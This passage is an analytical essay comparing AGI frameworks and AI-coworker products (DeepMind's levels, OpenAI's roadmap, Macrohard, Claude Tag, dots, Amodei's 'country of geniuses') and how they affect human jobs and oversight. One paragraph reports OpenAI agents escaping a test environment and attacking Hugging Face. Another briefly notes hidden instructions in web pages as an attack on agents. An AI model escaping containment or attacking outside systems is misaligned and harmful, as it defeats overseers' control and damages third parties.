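Confusingly, both scales have a level called "expert". On the performance scale, it means the AI does better than nine in ten skilled people, and on the autonomy scale, it means the AI leads the work.

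The DeepMind paper devotes a whole scale to AI acting without human direction, and OpenAI's levels include agents that take actions. Axios's remark that neither company's levels cover such AI is therefore wrong about DeepMind's and doubtful about OpenAI's. The DeepMind paper has no equivalent of OpenAI's organization level. Its percentiles compare AI with individuals, and a system could beat every individual at a task and still do worse than a company of 10,000 people.

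Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone uses them. A law allowing only humans to serve as judges would therefore not affect a system's level. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the exceptional level and describe it as a threshold of "labor replacement". The charter's definition refers only to outperforming humans, so Morris and colleagues, at least, took outperforming people to mean replacing them.

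They also ask whether the people in the comparison may use tools, which the charter doesn't specify. They suggest comparing self-driving cars with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace. OpenAI instead defines its reasoner level by comparing AI with a person who has no tools.

Aguilera Briones rates the DeepMind framework high on breadth and on being explicit about autonomy, but only partial on human comparison and stability over time. The framework also has no test. It does not specify which tasks count or what share a system must pass, so two people could agree on all the definitions and still put the same system at different levels.

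### One medical system in three roles

A system that diagnoses patients in general practice better than 90% of family doctors would be an expert narrow AI. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients a week for 20 minutes each, which takes 300 hours. Each doctor spends 30 hours a week with patients, so the clinic employs ten doctors.

If the clinic uses the system as a tool, the doctor questions and examines the patient and decides what is wrong. The system summarizes old records and checks that new drugs won't interact with current ones. If this cuts the visit to 16 minutes, the clinic needs eight doctors for the same patients.

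As a collaborator, the system lists possible diagnoses while the doctor makes a separate list. They compare the lists and agree on which tests to order, and the doctor does the physical examination. If the visit takes 12 minutes, the clinic needs six doctors. It could instead keep 20-minute visits and all ten doctors, and spend the extra time on difficult cases.

As an agent, the system interviews patients, orders tests, diagnoses and prescribes. It refers patients to a doctor only when it classifies their cases as beyond its ability. If it refers 5% of patients and each still gets 20 minutes with a doctor, those visits take 15 hours a week, half of one doctor's time.

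The software is equally skilled in all three versions, but the clinic needs eight doctors in the first, six in the second and half of one doctor's time in the third. These figures are invented and assume a fixed number of patients. Going by the table, the agent version would probably be rash, because according to the paper, full autonomy is likely to work only with much more capable general systems. But IDx-DR is a narrow system that can work alone on a narrow enough task, so the paper's pairings of capability and autonomy are rough guides.

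Morris and colleagues write that greater capability unlocks new ways of working with AI but does not determine which one people use. If $s$ is a system's skill and $a_{\max}(s)$ is the highest autonomy at which a system that skilled works acceptably, then the autonomy people actually give it can be any level $a$ with

$$0 \le a \le a_{\max}(s).$$

"Levels of AGI" says that a more skilled system can be given more independence, but people can still choose to give it less. For example, people might still want to drive a fully self-driving car by hand to teach a learner, to take a license exam or for fun. OpenAI's single scale, by contrast, ties each level of skill to its own degree of independence.

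*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay, makes the same point by holding fixed an agent's model, tools and surroundings, as well as the user's request for research on how Americans use generative AI. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports when asked. In the next, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps keeping the data analysis. Further up, the agent plans and does the research itself and consults the user about what to pursue. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work directly. Above that, the user only approves or observes what the agent does.

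So the human role is a choice, and Morris and colleagues expect designers and users to settle how people work with AI. In the clinic, that probably means the software company and the clinic's managers, so the doctors whose jobs depend on the decision may have little say in it.

### Whether competition and speed take the choice away

A skeptic could accept all this and reply that the choice of how much autonomy to use won't last. A clinic that runs the system as an agent pays for half a doctor's time while its neighbor pays six doctors, so it can charge less, and the neighbor must follow or lose its patients. Every clinic would then use as much autonomy as the system can handle, so the system's skill would determine its autonomy after all. The DeepMind paper partly supports this objection. It lists mass displacement of workers as a risk of autonomy, at the level where AI leads the work, but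 elsewhere it predicts that job displacement will come with expert performance, as machines become able to replace people in more industries.

The argument works if patients choose mainly on price, if doctors add little to the software's results and if the law lets clinics do without them. Where doctors catch enough of the software's mistakes, a clinic that keeps them offers better care and can charge more for it. Competition can still leave a single clinic with no choice, but legislators can require a doctor to approve every diagnosis at all clinics, so that none can undercut the others by skipping that step.

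Speed adds a different pressure. Suppose a tenth of the time in a research project goes to human judgment about what to try and whether to believe the results, and AI does everything else $k$ times faster than people did. The project then takes

$$T = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{k}$$

of its original time. When $k = 10$, it takes 19% of the original time, and human judgment makes up about half of that. Handing the judgment to an equally fast AI would make the project about 1.9 times faster. When $k = 100$, human judgment takes up 92% of the remaining time, and handing it over would make the project almost 11 times faster. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the people who check it. OpenAI has noticed the first half of this in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) observes that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become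 the important bottlenecks.

OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They want an international organization that could, among other things, slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also said that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until companies share safety standards.

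In the summer of 2026, after a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This shows that a company can slow down even while racing its competitors. A less encouraging example came in August, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The computing power used for training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. These figures measure computing power, not human oversight, but they suggest that limits on one system may mostly redirect a company's effort.

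Competition and speed therefore make high autonomy more likely, but not inevitable. The pressure is strongest where a person's contribution is slow and its value is hard to measure, as with much supervision.

### From research intern to automated researcher

OpenAI's more recent roadmap concerns only its own occupation, AI research. In October 2025 Altman said on a livestream that the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, described the researcher as fully automated.

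On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both defined the goal and judged the result, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

The details fit the modest definition. Over the previous six months, humans had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. On the DeepMind scale, this looks like a consultant, or at most a collaborator. The definition also covers only an intern's tasks, not the whole job, which includes learning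 to become a researcher. A company that gives all its beginners' work to AI will have to train its future researchers some other way.

OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has described that goal in different ways. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". In September the company described a researcher that works "under human supervision". Kahn explains it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. "Fully automated" would put the system at the top of the DeepMind autonomy scale, while "in tandem" suggests a collaborator. But "fully automated" may have been the reporter's phrase and not Altman's, so it isn't clear that the plan changed.

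The June wording commits OpenAI to very little about jobs. If its researchers kept working as before and AI did three times as much research as they did, AI would do 75% of the total and nobody would lose a job. If OpenAI kept its output fixed instead, the same 75% would mean dismissing three-quarters of its researchers. By mid-August 2026, its agents were already working 3.1 days for every day of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures the work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

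Altman and Pachocki also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to set direction, make trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. They give up the idea that more skilled AI must mean less human involvement. But one person can set the direction for a great many agents, so a company could keep people in charge of research while employing few of them.

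OpenAI's main argument for automating research is that making AI safe is a hard research problem that its researchers will need AI's help to solve in time. But AI that can help with safety research could also help build more capable AI faster. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### Macrohard, a software company run by AI

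Elon Musk's AI company xAI has tried to build something close to OpenAI's organization level directly through Macrohard, a project that aims to reproduce the work of a software company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, and the AI unit is now called SpaceXAI. Musk plans to rename it SpaceXSI but has not announced a date, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*.

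Musk presented Macrohard in March 2026 as a joint project of xAI and Tesla. Knobloch reports in *„Macrohard“: Elon Musk announces joint project by xAI and Tesla* that it would combine Tesla's AI agent, Digital Optimus, with xAI's language model, Grok, which would act as the navigator.

SpaceX's filings for its public share sale are more informative than the announcements, since a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1, defines Macrohard as a platform in development that is designed to emulate digital workflows, augment people's use of computers and "create a fully AI-operated software company". The definition includes both helping workers and running a company without them. An earlier version of the filing lists management and entire business processes among the work Macrohard should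 be able to take on.

According to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), that filing says Macrohard is in the "very early stages" and that SpaceX and Tesla had not agreed on money, intellectual property or how long they would work together. Electrek suspects that the timing of Musk's announcements had more to do with selling shares than with engineering.

Macrohard's target was roughly September to October 2026, according to Digital Today (2026), but it is unclear whether the project met it. In mid-September SpaceXAI held a three-day livestream about building a company from scratch with Grok Bot, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI to Livestream Building a Company From Scratch With Grok Bot* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. Starting a company with AI's help is much easier than having AI run one, and a livestream can't show whether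 the company would survive a year of bugs, unhappy customers and unpaid invoices.

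## AI described as a remote worker and as a country of geniuses

A "drop-in remote worker" is an AI that would join an existing company and do the work of one computer-based employee. It would have to fit in with the company's staff, unlike a company run entirely by AI, which is what Elon Musk wants Macrohard to become. Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the phrase in "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays he released on June 4, 2024.

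Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), which argues that his forecasts rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in the subject. The drop-in remote worker is his forecast and not the official goal of OpenAI or any other company.

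### Three missing abilities

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was already intelligent enough for "a decent chunk of many people's jobs". He thinks it lacked three abilities that would have let it use that intelligence at work.

One thing GPT-4 lacked, in Aschenbrenner's view, was the context of a job. He compared it to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. Such a person is not much use on the first morning but is quite useful a month later. Aschenbrenner expected that models able to take in very long texts could learn this context by reading what a new employee would read.

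GPT-4 also could not plan and carry out long projects. Aschenbrenner measured this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week of thought comes to

$$100 \times 60 \times 40 = 240{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

He judged that GPT-4 could think coherently for only hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. A scientist limited to a few minutes on each problem would not discover much. To work for weeks, a model would have to plan, notice its own mistakes and try something else when a plan failed.

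The last missing ability was using a computer as a person does. Aschenbrenner compared the ChatGPT of the time to a person in an isolated box who could only exchange text messages. An AI remote worker would join video calls, send emails, read shared documents and use the same software as everyone else.

With all three abilities, a company could train the AI for its role like a new employee and let it work independently on a large project for weeks. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 such systems could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. He added that progress might stall, and that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

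He is less clear about whether the remote worker would work with people or replace them. One paragraph describes "drop-in remote worker replacements", and the next describes experts that "work beside us as coworkers". His definition of AGI, a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, is closer to replacement.

### Why an existing post is easy to fill

Aschenbrenner predicted that the remote worker would be much easier for companies to adopt than the weaker systems before it. To get value from the weaker systems, a company has to change how its staff work and build software around the AI. He thought a company could skip most of this with a remote worker.

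A clerk who pays a company's bills opens emailed invoices, compares them with orders, asks suppliers about discrepancies, enters the amounts in the accounts and gets a manager's approval for large payments. A tool that only reads invoices does one part of this job. Somebody still has to send it the invoices, move its output into the accounts and decide which cases need a person.

The tool may not save any wages either. If it does 60% of the clerk's work, a company with one clerk still needs a clerk. A company with five could manage with

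$$5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 2,$$

but only after it regroups what is left of five jobs into two. The health-check company iKang did something similar when it pooled its scan reading in regional centers.

An AI remote worker would take over the clerk's login and inbox and report to the same manager. Suppliers would write to the same address, and the manager would approve the same payments. Nobody else at the company would have to work differently, because the company already organizes its work around someone in that post.

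Aschenbrenner inferred that the economic effect could come as a jump. Companies might still be reorganizing around weaker systems when AI remote workers arrive and make much of that reorganization unnecessary. This would hurt employees, because slow reorganization gives them time to retire, retrain or find another employer.

A company could also add an AI remote worker to its staff without dismissing anyone, as it does with most new employees. But a system that can do a clerk's whole job makes the clerk easy to replace, while software that only reads invoices does not.

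### From virtual collaborators to AI coworkers

Frontier developers soon described their own products in similar terms, though they may have reached the idea independently. At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic planned to build "virtual collaborators". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quotes him describing a personal assistant at work that writes and tests code, talks to coworkers, writes documents and "checks in with you every once in a while".

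Anthropic published a timeline soon afterwards, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a new version of its AI model. In 2024, Claude had helped people do their current work better. In 2025 it would do "hours of independent work for you", as quoted by Marketing AI Institute. By 2027 it would find "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code*. The timeline had Claude becoming much more independent, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic still saw the release as a step toward AI that truly augments human capabilities.

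The products followed in 2026:

- **Cowork** (January) gives Claude access to a folder on the user's computer, where it can sort files, turn a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses or draft a report from notes. Using it is like "leaving messages for a coworker", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026).
- **Frontier** (February) is OpenAI's platform on which a business can "hire AI coworkers", in the words of OpenAI (2026).
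- **Claude Tag** (June) adds Claude to Slack, a messaging service for workplaces, where employees can give it tasks by mentioning its name.
- **ChatGPT Work** (July) is an OpenAI agent that makes documents, spreadsheets and presentations and can work on a complex task for hours.
- **Dots** (September) are OpenAI assistants that run all the time and "take on ongoing responsibilities", as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them. On December 2 OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide.

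Together, these products offer early versions of all three abilities on Aschenbrenner's list. Claude Tag learns about a team's work by following its Slack channels and can work on a project for hours or days, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

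### Who sets the task

A Cowork user decides what Claude should do, and Claude plans how to do it. Amodei's virtual collaborator would have worked in much the same way, for one person. With Claude Tag, by contrast, anyone in a Slack channel can by default give it work or continue a task a colleague started. Administrators decide which channels, data and tools it can use, and how much it can spend.

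Claude Tag can also schedule tasks for itself. If administrators turn on "ambient" behavior, it follows up on tasks that people seem to have forgotten. OpenAI intends dots to go further and help before the user asks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the store's refund policy and starts a claim once the user approves.

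Here the system proposes the task and the user only approves or rejects it. Deciding what needs doing is a large part of the work of managers and experienced employees, so a system that finds useful work for itself could take over some of their tasks as well as those of their juniors. Saving someone $300 on a television is much simpler, though, than deciding what a sales team should do next month.

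### Who checks the work

Anthropic says Claude asks before taking any significant action in Cowork, but it still advises users to give very clear instructions because Claude might misunderstand them and delete files. OpenAI's dots contact users only when something needs attention. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that dots ask permission before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software. Users can also add their own rules.

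Such permissions protect against dangerous actions, but they do little to catch bad work. A dot that puts the wrong growth rate in a sales forecast has not deleted anything or changed a password, so the permissions would not stop it. Someone who understands the forecast has to check it, and if the user doesn't, the error goes to whoever receives the forecast.

Two accounts of Claude Tag differ on whether it writes code or approves it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of the code of Anthropic's product team. Cat Wu, an Anthropic product head, said it was "approving and incorporating" 65% of the code changes that the team submitted, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*. If Claude approves code as well as writing it, it has taken over much of the reviewer's task, which engineers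 could still do if Claude only wrote the code.

Anthropic's own wording is probably more reliable, since Nolan was paraphrasing. It also fits the product's documentation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, when someone reports a bug, Claude Tag returns a draft "pull request", a proposed change to a program that other people can examine before they accept it. Administrators can see a log of everything Claude has done and who asked for it. The log helps people trace mistakes after they happen, but doesn't require anyone to review the work first.

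OpenAI's Frontier includes built-in evaluations that show "human managers and AI coworkers" what is working. A manager who supervises people can usually ask them how sure they are of a result, and gradually learns whose work needs a second look. Evaluations would have to give the manager similar information about AI coworkers. Otherwise the manager would have to check everything, which would use up much of the time the AI saved.

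### Whose post each product could fill

Cowork can do tasks that almost every office worker has now and then, such as sorting files or listing expenses. An employee who hands these tasks to Claude still has the rest of the job to do. Cowork doesn't match any one job, though personal assistant comes closest, and most of its users presumably never had an assistant.

Claude Tag comes closer. Anthropic suggests using it to sort incoming requests, answer questions about company data, chase approvals, turn discussions into documents and fix bugs. Such tasks are most of the job for some people, such as support staff, junior data analysts and project coordinators. Still, a single Claude that serves a whole channel would take over small parts of many jobs before it took over all of one. In one example from Anthropic's own offices, a sales representative asked for a document that would explain a new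 feature to customers. The request went to an employee in product marketing, who kept the task but finished it faster because Claude Tag helped turn a Slack discussion into the document.

OpenAI writes that the AI coworkers on Frontier take on "many of the tasks people already do on a computer", which is less than a whole job. In one of its case studies, engineers at a hardware company spent nearly half their time finding out why tests had failed. AI coworkers cut the time needed to find the cause of a failure from about four hours to a few minutes. OpenAI reports that this saved thousands of hours a year but does not say whether the company then designed more hardware or employed fewer engineers.

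Of these products, dots are the most like employees in OpenAI's description, because they take on responsibilities as well as tasks. According to *Introducing dots*, OpenAI also offers "specialist dots" for organizations and plans to let users assign work to teams of dots. Their responsibility is limited, however. If a dot fails to renew an insurance policy, it cannot lose its job or pay for the damage, and the employee who relied on it will have to explain what happened.

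Press coverage has sometimes claimed more than the companies have. McNeal's (2026) article on ChatGPT Work is headlined *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, but it describes an agent that might, for instance, turn customer research into a marketing brief, which is a substantial task but one of many in a marketing manager's job.

### Whether the picture leads to too much independence

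The comparison with workers influenced how OpenAI designed Frontier. OpenAI says it looked at how businesses "already scale people". Businesses introduce new employees to the work, give them feedback and set limits on what they may do, and OpenAI concluded that AI coworkers need the same things.

A critic could object that the comparison leads developers to build more independence than users need. An engineer with a failed hardware test needs to know why it failed, whether the answer comes from a colleague with a name and a memory or from a button marked "explain". Developers can choose how much independence to give a model, and those who set out to build an employee will tend to choose more.

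Extra independence also creates problems. A system that misunderstands the task in the first minute can waste hours before anyone notices. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the system reads, and can do more damage if the system has access to more files and accounts. Anthropic warns Cowork users about this risk. A system that remembers its user's conversations also collects a lot of personal data, which Forlini suggests may be why OpenAI at first kept dots out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. And many workers already complain of "workslop", AI output so full of mistakes that correcting it takes more time than the tool saves, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*.

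One reply is Aschenbrenner's argument about reorganization. Users of a tool with little independence have to fit it into their work themselves, explaining the background each time, copying results from one program to another and deciding what comes next. Anthropic makes a similar case for Cowork, whose users no longer have to keep providing context or reformatting Claude's output. Users also seem to want more independent tools. Anthropic built Cowork after people had started using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, for many other kinds of work.

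The reply is convincing about delegation, since someone with 400 badly named files wants them renamed without having to approve each name. It is less convincing about systems that could do a whole job, because the people who repurposed Claude Code were handing over tasks they had chosen themselves and were not asking for a colleague.

Experience with Frontier also counts against the idea that companies can simply drop in an AI worker. OpenAI agrees with Aschenbrenner that the main obstacle is no longer the models' intelligence. But Frontier has to connect a company's databases, customer records and internal software before the AI coworkers can use them, and OpenAI sends its own engineers to help. Human employees also need accounts and training, but companies rarely need a supplier's engineers to set them up. Frontier's setup may get easier as the product matures.

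Nolan lists three reasons why businesses have been slow to adopt AI. Employees lack training, company data is scattered across teams, and managers worry about who can see it. A more independent system would help with the lack of training, since people already know how to ask a colleague for something. Someone would still need to bring the data together, and managers would worry more about access.

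Anthropic responds to complaints about workslop by saying that Cowork uses the same design as Claude Code, and that engineers would not rely on Claude Code if its output needed constant correction. But engineers can test a program by running it, and a strategy memo has no equivalent test. Success in programming is therefore only moderate evidence that people can safely leave an agent to do other office work unsupervised.

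### The six properties of powerful AI

A virtual collaborator is one worker, while Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is millions of them. He defined it in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 2024, under the plainer name of powerful AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in January 2026. He has in mind an AI model, or perhaps several that interact, with six properties:

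1. **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. **Means of working.** It has everything that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
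3. **Independence.** It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and do it "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needs to.
4. **No body of its own.** It exists only on computers, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment, and in theory could design new ones for itself.
5. **Numbers and speed.** The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or other software, may slow it down.
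6. **Cooperation.** The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei's standard is much higher than Aschenbrenner's, because a drop-in remote worker only has to do a job as well as the person who has it now, and that person is usually not a genius. Amodei is also more specific than OpenAI's charter about how skilled and independent the AI must be and whether it needs a body. He does not mention economic value, price or what share of all work the AI must do, so he avoids most of the charter's problems with counting.

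The first property is less exact than it sounds, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, and winners are not usually outstanding outside their own subject. The standard is very high if powerful AI must know more biology than a prizewinning biologist, but fairly low if it must only program better than that biologist. Amodei's examples and the phrase "most capable humans" suggest that he means the best people in each field.

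In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further.

### How many workers the country would have

A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much as

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

people of the same ability, if nothing held them up. These ten million would work without pause. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the copies would match

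$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{168}{40} = 42{,}000{,}000$$

full-time employees.

One million copies at ten times human speed would equal 10 million people, which is below even the low end of the definition because it specifies millions of copies. At 100 times human speed, one million copies would equal 100 million people working without pause. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses who take ten mental steps for every one of ours, which would equal 500 million people. *Situational Awareness Summarized* gives up to 100 million "human-equivalents" for Aschenbrenner's version. These estimates range from 10 million to 500 million and are best read as illustrations of scale.

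All of them assume that the copies never wait. Suppose a biology experiment takes a person two days of planning and analysis and eight days of waiting for cells to grow. A copy that thinks ten times faster finishes in 8.2 days instead of 10. It could plan other experiments while it waits, so the number of experiments could still rise a great deal until the laboratories were full. After that, more copies would lead to better choices of experiment but not many more experiments.

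Computing power is another limit on the country of geniuses. Amodei assumes that the computers used for training can run the copies afterward, but a developer will also want those computers to train the next model, which would leave fewer to run the copies.

The copies would also resemble each other more than ten million people do. People have different educations and habits, so one may notice what another has overlooked, whereas copies of a single model might all overlook the same thing. Training groups of copies for different work, as Amodei suggests, might reduce this problem, but a second opinion from a near-identical copy would still be less useful than one from an independent expert.

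### New inhabitants or new employees

A country of geniuses could add to the work people do or take over work they do now. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the results for workers are very different.

If the copies did only research that nobody does now, such as looking for treatments for thousands of rare diseases that no scientist is studying, they would not take anyone's job. They would probably need more laboratory technicians to run their experiments, at least until robots could do it, because they have no bodies. But if they did existing desk work, and the amount of that work stayed the same, they could do the jobs of 42 million people.

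The word "country" suggests the first case, because we usually think of a new country as having its own economy. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because people who move to a country or trade with it create work for others when they buy food, clothes and haircuts. AI copies would need electricity and computer chips, but none of these things. Their earnings would go to their owners, and the effect on other people's jobs would depend partly on how the owners spent the money.

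The owners would also decide what the copies did, and could reassign them overnight. Existing jobs are commercially attractive because an employer who pays someone $80,000 a year already has a budget for that work, while research on a rare disease may have no paying customer. But a cure for a common disease could earn far more than a few thousand salaries, so profit would not always favor existing jobs.

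Some of Amodei's six properties suit new work better than existing jobs. Proving an unsolved theorem means doing something no human has done, and no ordinary job requires someone smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Extreme speed also has limited value in most existing jobs. At 100 times human speed, a bookkeeper's 2,000-hour year would take 20 hours, and the company would then have to wait for more invoices. Speed is more useful in research, where there is usually another question to work on.

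The second and third properties fit existing jobs. The means of working on Amodei's list are, in effect, a remote employee's equipment, and he compares the AI's independence with that of a "smart employee". By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, such a system could step into a job with little reorganization. The comparison leaves room for a boss who assigns tasks and answers questions. But one boss could direct a great many copies, and under the second property the AI can also give directions to humans.

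The AI's lack of a body would protect the jobs of people who work with their hands as long as capable robots were scarce. Because copies of the AI can cooperate, they could staff a new research institute or take over an existing company department by department, as at the top level of OpenAI's five-level scale.

New research is the harder of the two uses. An AI that could find treatments for rare diseases could also do its laboratory's accounts, but the reverse may not be true. A developer who built powerful AI purely for new research would therefore also have built a system that could fill most remote jobs. The developer could refuse to sell it for that purpose, or could build a narrower system that was good only at biology, though that system would not meet Amodei's definition, which requires ability in most fields.

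Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" describes advances that AI could bring in biology, neuroscience and economic development. At Davos he said that AI would first assist people, who would develop skills that complement it, but would gradually become better than them at almost everything. Society would then have to rethink how it organizes the economy. In his 2026 essay he calls AI a general substitute for human labor and lists mass unemployment as a possible result even if the country of geniuses only takes part peacefully in the world economy.

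## Company goals that are not stated as replacing workers

Some companies describe what they are building without comparing it to paid workers. Google DeepMind defines AGI by mental abilities, Meta and Microsoft name the people their AI should serve, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they don't want to replace people. Fletcher and Khan argue that how a company frames AGI shapes what people measure, what the company works on first and which problems it can put off. If so, a team working toward one of these goals should end up building a different system than a team trying to build an AI worker would.

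### AGI as a set of mental abilities

Google DeepMind's phrase, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", does not mention wages or prices, but it includes no test. In March 2026, DeepMind researchers proposed a way to build one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

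Evaluators would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty and keep the questions private, so that they could not be in any model's training data. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators would then calculate the percentage of these adults the AI beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

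Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. This is a stricter standard than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated to each other, the share of people above the median on all ten would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but most workers would presumably still fail. An AI could therefore be good enough for many jobs before it met this standard.

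Many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of human ability tests. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a system with all 100 is AGI. The group has published scores for AI systems on this scale.

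| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
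| Storing long-term memories | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are old, since Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists no model after GPT-5. Products such as Claude Tag and OpenAI's dots now keep track of earlier work, so a current system would probably score higher on memory.

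The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, so that one very low score pulls down the rest. In general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks in four of five subjects and zero in culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but its geometric mean is only 6.3. (A true zero would make the mean zero, so the calculation evidently uses a tiny positive number instead.)

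Neither average is right for every purpose. An accountant can be excellent at the job while knowing nothing about films, but can't do it at all if they forget every client overnight. Aguilera Briones raises a more basic doubt about whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. For example, a person who can recite a list of 20 numbers has an unusually good memory, but storing the same list shows very little about a computer's ability.

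### From abilities to jobs

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labor economically obsolete. Replacement AI includes physical work, which their definition of AGI leaves out. It must also be affordable, a condition OpenAI's charter does not state.

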